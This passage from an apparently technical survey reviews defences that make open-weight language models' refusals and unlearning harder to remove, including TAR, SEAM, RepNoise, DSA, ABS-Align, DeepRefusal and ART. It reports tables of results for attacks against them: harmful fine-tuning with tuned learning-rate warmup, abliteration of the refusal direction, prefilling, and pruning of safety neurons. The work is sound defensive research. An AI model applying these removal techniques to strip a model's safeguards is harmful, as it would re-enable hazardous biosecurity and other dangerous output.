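Tamirisa and colleagues tested knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert topics related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. They fine-tuned each biosecurity model in 26 ways, for 500 steps each, and averaged the results. RMU, one of the methods they compared, pushes activations on hazardous text towards noise. The second column below gives accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, excluding subjects related to biosecurity.

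| Safeguard | Other knowledge | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The original model scored 45.5 points above chance. After the attacks, the RMU model scored 39.9 points above chance and the TAR model 10.2, so the average attack recovered 88% of the original margin with RMU and 22% with TAR. The TAR model also ended close to chance on chemical security (27.1%, compared with 46.0% for RMU) and cybersecurity (28.6%, compared with 42.2% for RMU).

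TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated knowledge by 12.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU. Reducing $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 recovered most of that loss, giving 62.5% on other knowledge, but raised biosecurity accuracy after the attacks to 39.9%. With only the first stage, Random Mapping, biosecurity accuracy was 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% after them. With only the second stage, it was 47.3% before and 35.5% after, so nearly all of the resistance to fine-tuning came from the simulated attacks used in that stage.

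The protection was weaker against attacks that differed from the simulated ones. In the biosecurity training, every simulated attack changed all the weights and used one of two learning rates. TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates not used in training. An earlier version also failed against an attack that switched datasets partway through. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to training, accuracy after the full attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch weaknesses they know about, but an attacker can still choose an attack they haven't thought of.

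Where TAR did keep hazardous knowledge low, accuracy on other subjects was also low after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because it is the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that it would also affect an ordinary user whose data included some restricted material. Fine-tuning on economics texts caused no such damage. It raised accuracy on economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This was a gentle test, however, because its learning rate was one-tenth of the lower of the two used in the biosecurity training.

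### The durability re-evaluation

The 26 attacks covered only a small part of what an attacker might try. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the token-depth study but a largely different team, tested how far the results depended on details of those attacks. TAR's developers had reported that two of the original biosecurity attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues reran these three attacks on the published TAR model with the original code, five times each, changing only the random seed. The reported results fell within the range they found, but the best run of each attack, which is all an attacker needs, reached more than 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama-3.

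They also found that in the failed attacks, the first few updates had extremely large gradients and the loss jumped. The model seems to have been damaged before it could learn anything. Warming up the learning rate for longer and then decaying it gradually removed the jump, and the attack then succeeded consistently. Much of the protection therefore depended on the start of the attack, which is the weakness that maximising entropy was meant to avoid. Even fine-tuning on the biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone largely restored accuracy on the hazardous questions, which suggests that TAR had hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it.

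With an earlier version of the model, putting the questions in Llama-3's normal chat format and reading the model's full replies instead of just the first token raised accuracy from about 25% to more than 45%, without any fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised paper, which traced the chat-format weakness to hazardous material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. Retraining on cleaned data removed the weakness, as Qi and colleagues confirmed. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that a software fault had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks used only data orders from TAR's training. After fixing this, they too saw results vary widely at 1,000 steps, but they report that in nearly all their attacks TAR's resistance was consistent across data orders for 500 steps. The revised paper claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps, where the original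 claimed up to 5,000.

The revised figures are averages over three seeds, which makes the defence look stronger than it is against an attacker who can keep the best result. The revised tests also include a short warmup, but not the longer one with decay that Qi and colleagues found most reliable. Even so, some attacks took hundreds of steps against TAR, while other safeguards failed within tens of steps. TAR therefore made safeguards harder to remove, but only for attacks similar to those in training.

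The retrained model answered 100 basic biology questions, such as what microbiology is, much less fluently than the original model did. Its score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, largely because it often wrote nonsense. The retraining was meant to protect one safeguard against fine-tuning, but it weakened another, the refusal of harmful requests, before any attack. The rate of harmful replies rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on HEx-PHI and from 22.2% to 32.2% on SORRY-Bench, both of which are sets of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of the effect of its earlier refusal training.

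### Self-destructive models

Harmful fine-tuning may often ruin a TAR model, and a developer could design a model to break in this way. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method meant to produce a model that works normally and accepts harmless fine-tuning but loses its general abilities when someone trains it on harmful answers.

SEAM relies on a relation between two gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_a$, which changes the loss on ordinary text by approximately

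$$-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the attacker's update improves the model on both kinds of text. If they point in opposite directions, the dot product is negative and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore includes the cosine similarity of the two gradients in its loss and trains it towards −1:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}+\beta\,\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

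The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the model's loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage in taking them. Its logarithm limits the harm to the model during SEAM's own training. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ is the ordinary loss on refusals of harmful requests, and it also helps preserve the model's usefulness. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives of the loss. Wang and colleagues avoid computing them by measuring how each gradient changes when the weights move very slightly in a chosen direction.

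The main tests of SEAM used Llama-2-7B. In one test, a model was trained with SEAM on seven categories of harm and then attacked with data from the others. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score, in percent, and general ability is the mean score on four benchmarks.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
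| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the two highest learning rates, the model was harmless because it could no longer write useful text. At a learning rate of 0.00005, it kept most of its general ability and still scored very low on harmfulness, so lost ability doesn't fully explain the low scores. SEAM also resisted an attack that mixed harmful examples into ordinary data. With 20% harmful examples, its harmfulness score was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the original model, and its general ability was unaffected. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general ability, which is good evidence that the term works as intended.

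They acknowledge that an attacker might optimise for harmful answers while also protecting the model's abilities. They tested one such attack, which added a loss on ordinary tasks, and report that SEAM withstood it, but leave attacks designed specifically to bypass SEAM for future work. A more basic limit is that the cosine term affects only someone who follows the gradient of the harmful loss, so an attacker who changes the weights in another way, or doesn't change them, never triggers the damage.

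### Representation noising

RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues (2024), tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the original results, a RepNoise model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, though its developers warned that high learning rates could defeat the method.

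The original test of RepNoise always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates that RepNoise was supposed to withstand, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The attacks succeeded more consistently when a standard training library replaced the original code.

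Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise neither improves nor worsens the model's safety at inference, when people use the model without changing its weights. If their fine-tuning results hold, this is dissociation, because RepNoise made the model's alignment much harder to remove but no more resistant to attacks on the prompt or reply. The later tests make it doubtful that alignment became harder to remove at all.

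### Abliteration and prefilling

TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two attacks on them that involve no training. This directly tests whether making alignment harder to remove also deepens it on weight locality and token depth. They applied SEAM and the refusal version of TAR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same conversation data for both.

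For abliteration, they estimated a refusal direction at each layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then removed it from the output matrices of one layer at a time, at three strengths, which gave 96 edited versions of the model. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of the 96 complied. For prefilling, they started every reply with the same short phrase agreeing to help and beginning a list. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

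| Test set | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Original | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Original | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Original | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
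| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, with relative reductions of 14% on BeaverTails, 4% on HarmBench and 1% on AdvBench. This fits how SEAM works, since its defense depends on the attack following a gradient, and abliteration removes a direction without following one. TAR did much better, with relative reductions of 69%, 66% and 36% on the same benchmarks, but its 66% on HarmBench is probably wrong.

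Kuo and colleagues also measured how often abliteration succeeds when the attacker has fewer than 96 attempts. In those results, the full search against TAR succeeds on 77% of HarmBench requests and 68% of AdvBench requests, while the earlier figures were 33% and 62%. The appendix repeats the higher figures without explaining the difference. The 77% is more credible, because five randomly chosen edits succeeded on 52% of the HarmBench requests, and a search that includes those edits can't do worse. With the higher figures, TAR's relative reduction in attack success falls to 21% on HarmBench and 30% on AdvBench.

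The BeaverTails result is the same in both places, but it depends on the classifier used to judge responses. In a further experiment, Kuo and colleagues used a different classifier and a held-out part of BeaverTails, and abliteration succeeded on 99% of requests to the original model and 83% of those to the TAR model, a relative reduction of only 16%.

TAR was more resistant when the attacker had a single attempt. With one edit, chosen for its success on separate validation requests, the ASR on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, compared with 5% for TAR without an attack. This suggests that no single edit worked well on TAR across many requests. But someone who has the weights can try 96 edits with little compute, and the tests didn't include Arditi and colleagues' method of editing every layer at once.

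Some of TAR's resistance may come from general damage. Its MMLU accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM. Abliteration also made TAR's answers to ordinary instructions less similar to reference answers, but made the original model's answers more similar. A model that answers badly will produce fewer replies that a judge counts as harmful, even if its refusals are not more widely distributed. Kuo and colleagues suggest instead that TAR resists because it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more clearly. In their plots of the edited models' activations, the two kinds of request were furthest apart in TAR and closest in the original model. The ASRs follow the same order, but three models are too few to establish a cause.

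Their TAR also differs from the published method in simulating attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that longer simulations gave longer-lasting resistance. The TAR model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests without any attack, four times the original model's rate. The shorter simulations may not be the cause, because the refusal model that Tamirisa and colleagues trained complied at a similar rate, about twice that of the model it started from.

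The prefilling results are harder to interpret. On BeaverTails, prefilling succeeded 70% less often against SEAM and 55% less often against TAR than against the original model, but both models also complied less often without a prefill. On the other two test sets, prefilling succeeded more often against TAR than against the original (13% compared with 10%, and 27% compared with 11%), and only slightly less often against SEAM. Smaller TAR models looked stronger on BeaverTails, where prefilling succeeded on 3% of requests to the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 30% and 37% for the originals. But Kuo and colleagues tested prefilling on the smaller models only with BeaverTails, the set on which the 8-billion-parameter TAR also looked best.

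The prefill was weak. It worked on at most 20% of requests to the original 8-billion-parameter model, which left little room for a safeguard to improve on that model. In the circuit-breaker tests, a prefill that restated the request had succeeded 84.9% of the time on the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Which gains in removability transfer

In the experiment with the different judge, Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data with 10% harmful and 90% harmless examples. The same safeguards therefore have an on-target and an off-target result, both measured with the same judge and test set.

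| Safeguard | ASR after fine-tuning | Relative reduction | ASR after abliteration | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | – | 99% | – |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 1% | 87% | 12% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 4% | 98% | 1% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 34% | 83% | 16% |

Of the three, only TAR had a clear on-target gain here, and about half of that gain, in relative terms, carried over to abliteration. This partial transfer from removability to weight locality is less impressive than the 69% reduction with the first judge, and general damage to the model may account for some of it. Kuo and colleagues also propose adding simulated abliteration to the training, which is a more direct way to get this resistance.

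SEAM barely resisted fine-tuning in this experiment, so its result doesn't clearly show dissociation. Kuo and colleagues trained it on different data and for four times as many steps as Wang and colleagues did. Their attack also used a lower learning rate than any in the table of SEAM's results above, and SEAM's protection was weakest at the lower rates. A version with the full on-target gain would probably still fail against abliteration, since its loss doesn't involve the refusal direction, but testing the original SEAM model against both attacks would settle the question. RepNoise's 12% can't count as transfer either, because RepNoise had almost no on-target gain in the same experiment.

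*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which reports the same two attacks on the same three test sets, concludes that current open-weight defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". This is fair for SEAM under abliteration but somewhat too strong for TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with much less effort than fine-tuning takes.

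There is no good evidence that making alignment harder to remove also adds token depth. Under prefilling, TAR lowers the attack success rate (ASR) on BeaverTails but raises it on AdvBench and HarmBench, and SEAM's advantage nearly disappears on HarmBench. TAR's refusal loss scores whole replies, so it could in principle affect late tokens, but TAR never trains the model to start refusing after a harmful opening. A fairer test would give TAR and its starting model long prefills of harmful text written for each request, as Zhang and colleagues did for recovery training.

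## Spreading refusal across weights and directions

Methods that target weight locality train a model to keep refusing after it loses any small part of its weights. They build on earlier work that measured how small a part of the weights refusal can depend on.

### Isolating the safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13-billion-parameter version for weights that matter to refusal and to little else. For each weight $W_{ij}$ they estimated how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a set of example replies would change if the weight became zero:

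$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

They calculated this score separately for refusals of harmful requests and for ordinary answers, and counted a weight as safety-critical if it ranked near the top for refusals but not for ordinary answers. The comparison was necessary because removing the weights with the highest refusal scores, without regard to their scores on ordinary answers, stopped the 7B model refusing but also cut its average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%, roughly what guessing would give.

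Removing fewer than 3% of all weights, while sparing those that ordinary answers need, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100% and kept accuracy above 50%. That is still a real loss of ability, since guessing would score about 37%. The researchers also split each weight matrix into components called ranks, each of which writes along a single direction. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect with less loss of ability. In one such edit, ASR rose to 71% for requests without an adversarial suffix and 97% for requests with one, while accuracy stayed at 58%.

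Scoring weights on only the opening of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", located the weights involved in refusal about as well as scoring them on the whole refusal. This fits the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, and it suggests that many of these weights help to produce the opening.

### Freezing them during fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues suggest that this sparsity may explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so easily. If fine-tuning removes refusal by damaging the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should preserve it. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, the harmless instruction dataset, while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores.

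| Weights frozen | ASR, 10 examples | ASR, 50 examples | ASR, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The percentages appear to be shares of the whole model, because they match 10% to 70% of the weights in the scored layers, which hold about 96% of the model's parameters. Freezing 9.6% should therefore cover nearly all of the safety-critical weights, which mostly ranked in the top 5% or so for safety, but it made no difference. Even freezing two-thirds of the model reduced ASR by only 7% in relative terms after 50 examples and 5% after 100.

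Fine-tuning can evidently remove refusal without changing the weights that carry it. Wei and colleagues suggest that it may create new pathways that bypass those weights. The concentration of refusal in a few weights therefore can't be the main reason it was easy to remove from this model. Qi and colleagues preserved refusal much better by constraining the model's predictions for its first five reply tokens while leaving all the weights free to change, though they used a different attack.

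The experiment covers one model and harmless data, and any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. It also doesn't show whether refusal spread over many more weights would take longer to bypass. Testing that requires a model with widely spread refusal, which several groups have since tried to build.

### Distributed safety alignment

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, aimed to make refusal survive the loss of thousands of neurons. Their neurons are in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers in a language model. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation $a_i$. Silencing the neuron changes its activation by $-a_i$, so the loss on refusals changes by approximately

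$$-a_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}}{\partial a_i}$$

A positive value means the neuron supports refusal. Distributed safety alignment (DSA) ranks neurons by the average of their positive values and silences the top 8,000 throughout training. At each step it also silences a random 15% of the others, so that refusal can't come to depend on another small group. In this condition the model trains on refusals to 2,000 harmful prompts and on ordinary answers, and only the feed-forward weights change. All neurons are active again after training.

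The main attack rescores the neurons in the finished model and removes about 3,700 of them. The table shows ASR on 313 harmful requests for this attack, two attacks that choose the same number of neurons by other criteria, and removal of the refusal direction.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | With DSA | Llama-3.2-3B | With DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pruning attack | 89% | 3% | 56% | 2% |
| Pruning by gradient | 76% | 3% | 97% | 5% |
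| Pruning by weight and activation size | 28% | 1% | 97% | 3% |
| Refusal direction removed | 96% | 92% | 42% | 5% |

Xie and colleagues repeated the main attack on the Qwen model, removing the neurons that had taken over refusal. ASR rose to 12% after a second round and stayed there after a third, by which point the attack had removed 10,191 neurons. In another test, they kept removing the dominant neurons until refusal weakened to a fixed threshold, which took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the DSA model. After the main attack, the DSA version of Qwen still answered all the harmless test prompts and scored about as well as before in mathematics, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the low ASRs.

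Much of this gain seems to come from the extra refusal training. Ordinary fine-tuning, or training with only one of the two kinds of silencing, left the Qwen model's ASR between 7% and 12% under the main attack, so at least nine-tenths of the fall from 89% to 3% didn't require the full method. The comparison of 183 neurons with 8,004 doesn't include an ordinarily fine-tuned model, so we can't tell from it how much of the spreading came from silencing neurons.

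A model can gain on one test of weight locality and hardly change on another. On Qwen, DSA gave a relative reduction of 97% under the main pruning attack but only 3% when the refusal direction was removed. This is probably because thousands of neurons can all write along the same direction. If some are pruned, the rest still contribute, but removing the direction cancels the contribution of every neuron. This doesn't happen in every model, since the relative reduction on Llama-3.2-3B was 87% when the direction was removed.

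DSA's harmful training examples are requests followed directly by refusals, with no harmful openings, so prefilling would fairly test transfer to token depth. Xie and colleagues tested neither prefilling nor harmful fine-tuning.

### Pruning safety neurons during training

ABS-Align, the method in *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026), removes neurons gradually. It first locates safety neurons with TwinBreak, an existing pruning attack. TwinBreak compares a model's activations on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and picks the 1% of neurons whose activations differ most. It then prunes these neurons and repeats the search, for a total of five rounds.

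ABS-Align first prunes the highest-scoring safety neurons and trains the rest of the model with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe replies, plus harmless examples. It prunes another group every few steps until all the original safety neurons are gone, then restores them at the end. Pruning them all at the start would leave a less capable model with little refusal behavior to build on.

They reran TwinBreak on the finished models and also tried removing the refusal direction and applying NeuroStrike, which uses linear classifiers to choose neurons. The scores below measure how useful the harmful replies are on a scale from 0 to 1, so they aren't attack success rates.

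| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Tripling the number of TwinBreak's rounds raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The models also complied less often with reworded harmful requests. Llama-3-8B's compliance rate, averaged over ten kinds of rewording, fell from 48% to 18%. Its rate of wrongly refusing harmless prompts that sound alarming also fell, from 5% to 1%, so the lower compliance didn't come from refusing everything.

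Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran better controls than most researchers in this area. On Gemma, DPO without pruning lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and pruning random neurons during DPO lowered it to 0.50. Pruning all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, and pruning them gradually gave 0.23. Gradual pruning therefore accounts for about 60% of the improvement from 0.71 to 0.23, and the additional safety training for the rest.

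These controls used only TwinBreak, so it isn't clear whether the pruning also caused the resistance to removing the refusal direction. It's also unclear why ABS-Align succeeded on that test with Qwen3-4B while DSA failed on Qwen2.5-7B. Possible reasons are that ABS-Align also trains the attention layers, that DPO penalises harmful replies directly, and that the models differ.

This work doesn't cover fine-tuning attacks, and its main experiments don't include prefilling. A prefilling test would need the DPO-only model as a control, because DPO alone can add some token depth.

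### Combined safety signals in pretraining

Refusal might also spread more widely if a model learns about harm in several ways during pretraining. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, pretrained on different data. One was trained on the raw mixture and another only on text that classifiers rated as safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, and some of these also included tags marking harmful content, example refusals, or both.

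After a single direction was removed from each model's activations, the version with all the safety signals lost the fewest refusals on 50 harmful prompts. The versions that combined rewritten text with either tags or refusals also lost relatively few. The version with only rewritten text had refused more of the prompts than any other before the edit but answered many of them afterwards, so a model's initial refusal rate is evidently a poor predictor of how well its refusals survive.

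Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but they didn't test this directly, because every version trained on refusals was also trained on filtered and rewritten text. Their edit may also have been weaker than the usual one. By their description, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations before looking for the main direction. This would cancel the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which Arditi and colleagues used as the refusal direction. The edit did reduce refusals in many of the models, so the direction it targeted has some connection to refusal. But it didn't reduce refusals in Qwen3, whereas removing the refusal direction worked well on Qwen3-4B in the ABS-Align tests. The ranking of the versions is therefore tentative. The main experiments also don't cover prefilling or fine-tuning.

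### Removing the refusal direction during training

DeepRefusal trains directly against removal of the refusal direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a separate team from the one behind DSA, calculate the direction once, as Arditi and colleagues did. While the model trains on refusals, they remove the direction from its activations at random:

$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

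Here $h$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $t$. $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the direction is removed from a given activation about a quarter of the time. The model therefore has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction.

The full method also includes recovery data, in which refusals follow 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the attack success rate from 92.5% to 0.2% when the refusal direction was removed, and from 86.8% to 0.4% under prefilling. The prefilling result isn't evidence of transfer, because the training included harmful openings. However, Xie and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two components, or with neither.

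| Training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ASR, refusal direction removed | ASR, prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With the direction removed at random | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| With both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

This is the clearest evidence so far that token depth and weight locality can improve separately. Each component almost eliminated the failure it was designed for and did little or nothing to reduce the other. Removing the refusal direction during training made refusal independent of that direction, but the model still continued harmful replies as often as before. Training on harmful openings taught the model to recover mid-reply, but the recovery apparently still relied on the refusal direction.

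Recovery data had a similar effect on two other models. With the refusal direction removed, ASR on Llama-2-7B was 80.6% after training with recovery data and 73.3% after training on refusals only. On Gemma-7B, the figures were 77.4% and 77.5%. The result for training that removes the direction but doesn't use harmful openings comes only from Llama-3.

Resistance to removing the refusal direction depends heavily on the method's settings and on the model. In runs with harmful openings, the attack success rate was 73.5% when the two probabilities were both 0.3, but fell to 3.3% when they were both 0.5. Using a different direction for each layer left the rate at 77.4%. On Llama-2-7B, even the full method left it at 36.9%.

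DeepRefusal carries over to another test of weight locality. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko pruned a DeepRefusal version of Llama-3-8B, its harmfulness score was 0.25 under TwinBreak and 0.06 under NeuroStrike, compared with 0.81 and 0.84 for the original model. But the DeepRefusal model also refused 48% of their harmless prompts that sound alarming, while the original refused 5%, so some of the improvement may come from a general readiness to refuse.

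Both groups also tested representation rerouting (RR), which had resisted steering in earlier experiments. On Llama-3, removing the direction computed from the rerouted model succeeded on only 1.2% of requests, but removing the original model's direction succeeded on 48.0%. On Llama-2 and Gemma, the more successful of these two attacks reached 66.0% and 39.5%. Across the three models, these higher rates are 27% to 50% below those for the original models, whereas RR reduced the success of prefilling by 82% to 99% in the same experiments. Pruning results on Llama-3 varied even more, with a harmfulness score of 0.16 under TwinBreak but 0.79 under NeuroStrike. RR therefore does improve weight locality, but only partially, and the gain is much smaller against an attacker who tries more than one method.

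Xie and colleagues treat fine-tuning attacks as a separate problem and didn't test them.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) in response to their own attacks. It is the only method in this group with results on all three measures. At each training step, ART estimates a refusal direction for every layer and tests the effect of removing each one from that layer's weights. It keeps the edit that makes harmful replies most likely, then computes a weight update that would make those replies less likely in the edited copy. As in tamper-resistant training (TAR), it applies that update to the original weights. A second loss preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

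ART was first tested on Gemma-3-1B, alone and on top of TAR and SEAM, the self-destructive training method. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without ART, then with it.

| Starting model | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
| SEAM | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

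Kuo and colleagues summarise ART's benefit as a reduction of 10% to 20%, meaning percentage points, which is roughly what ART adds to SEAM and TAR. On the original model, ART reduced abliteration's success by 44 points, though abliteration still worked about half the time. ART also made that model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none, which probably explains some of the reduction.

ART's loss covers whole harmful replies and makes each harmful token less likely given the harmful text before it. This is close to training against prefilling, so the improvement under prefilling may not be transfer to token depth. ART doesn't train on harmful openings followed by refusals, but it also doesn't act on weight locality alone. The DeepRefusal version without harmful openings is a cleaner test, and it showed no gain under prefilling.

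On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART alone lowered ASR under abliteration from 99% to 65%. After fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, ASR was 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without it. ART therefore made refusal harder to remove by editing a direction but not by fine-tuning, which is what we would expect from the freezing experiment if fine-tuning can bypass existing refusal mechanisms wherever they are. This result comes from one model with a moderate gain in locality, so a stronger method could still do better.

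Adding ART to TAR lowered ASR from 83% to 67% under abliteration and from 50.4% to 43.0% after fine-tuning. Since ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, most of the combined model's resistance to fine-tuning must come from TAR's simulated attacks. The further 7.4-point drop could be due to an interaction between the two methods or to variation between runs.

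## Comparisons of many defences under many attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, judge and settings for testing it. This makes it hard to tell whether a method that does well against one attack also does well against another. Two groups have avoided much of this problem by testing many defences against the same attacks.

### Eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks

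In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct lose hazardous biological knowledge. They saved eight checkpoints (copies of the weights) at even intervals during training with each method, which gave them 65 models when combined with the published TAR model.

Earlier sections described four of the methods (RR, TAR, RepNoise and RMU). A fifth combines RMU with latent adversarial training, which is explained below. Of the others, GradDiff raises the model's loss on hazardous text relative to its loss on harmless text. ELM trains the model to write as if it lacked the hazardous knowledge. PB&J removes the components of the activations that matter most to hazardous answers and least to other text.

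Five of the attacks changed only the input. Three searched automatically for adversarial text, one had a second language model propose it, and one used a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model itself:

- two added optimised perturbations, one to the input embeddings and one to the activations at an early layer;
- one pruned 15% of the weights;
- one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text;
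- two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one with LoRA and one by changing all the weights.

Only the last two tampering attacks, which Che and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning, trained the model on biology papers. Every attack had to find one change that worked on all the questions, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge and not an input that forces a particular answer.

The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions in WMDP for the best checkpoint of each method. Guessing gives 25%, and the brackets show the relative reduction in accuracy above that level, compared with the original model under its own best attack of the same kind. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

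| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% (96%) | 67% (9%) | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% (82%) | 57% (30%) | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% (72%) | 64% (15%) | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% (90%) | 65% (13%) | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% (74%) | 71% (0%) | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% (94%) | 66% (11%) | 7.6 |
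| TAR | 28% | 29% (92%) | 36% (76%) | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% (86%) | 64% (15%) | 7.8 |

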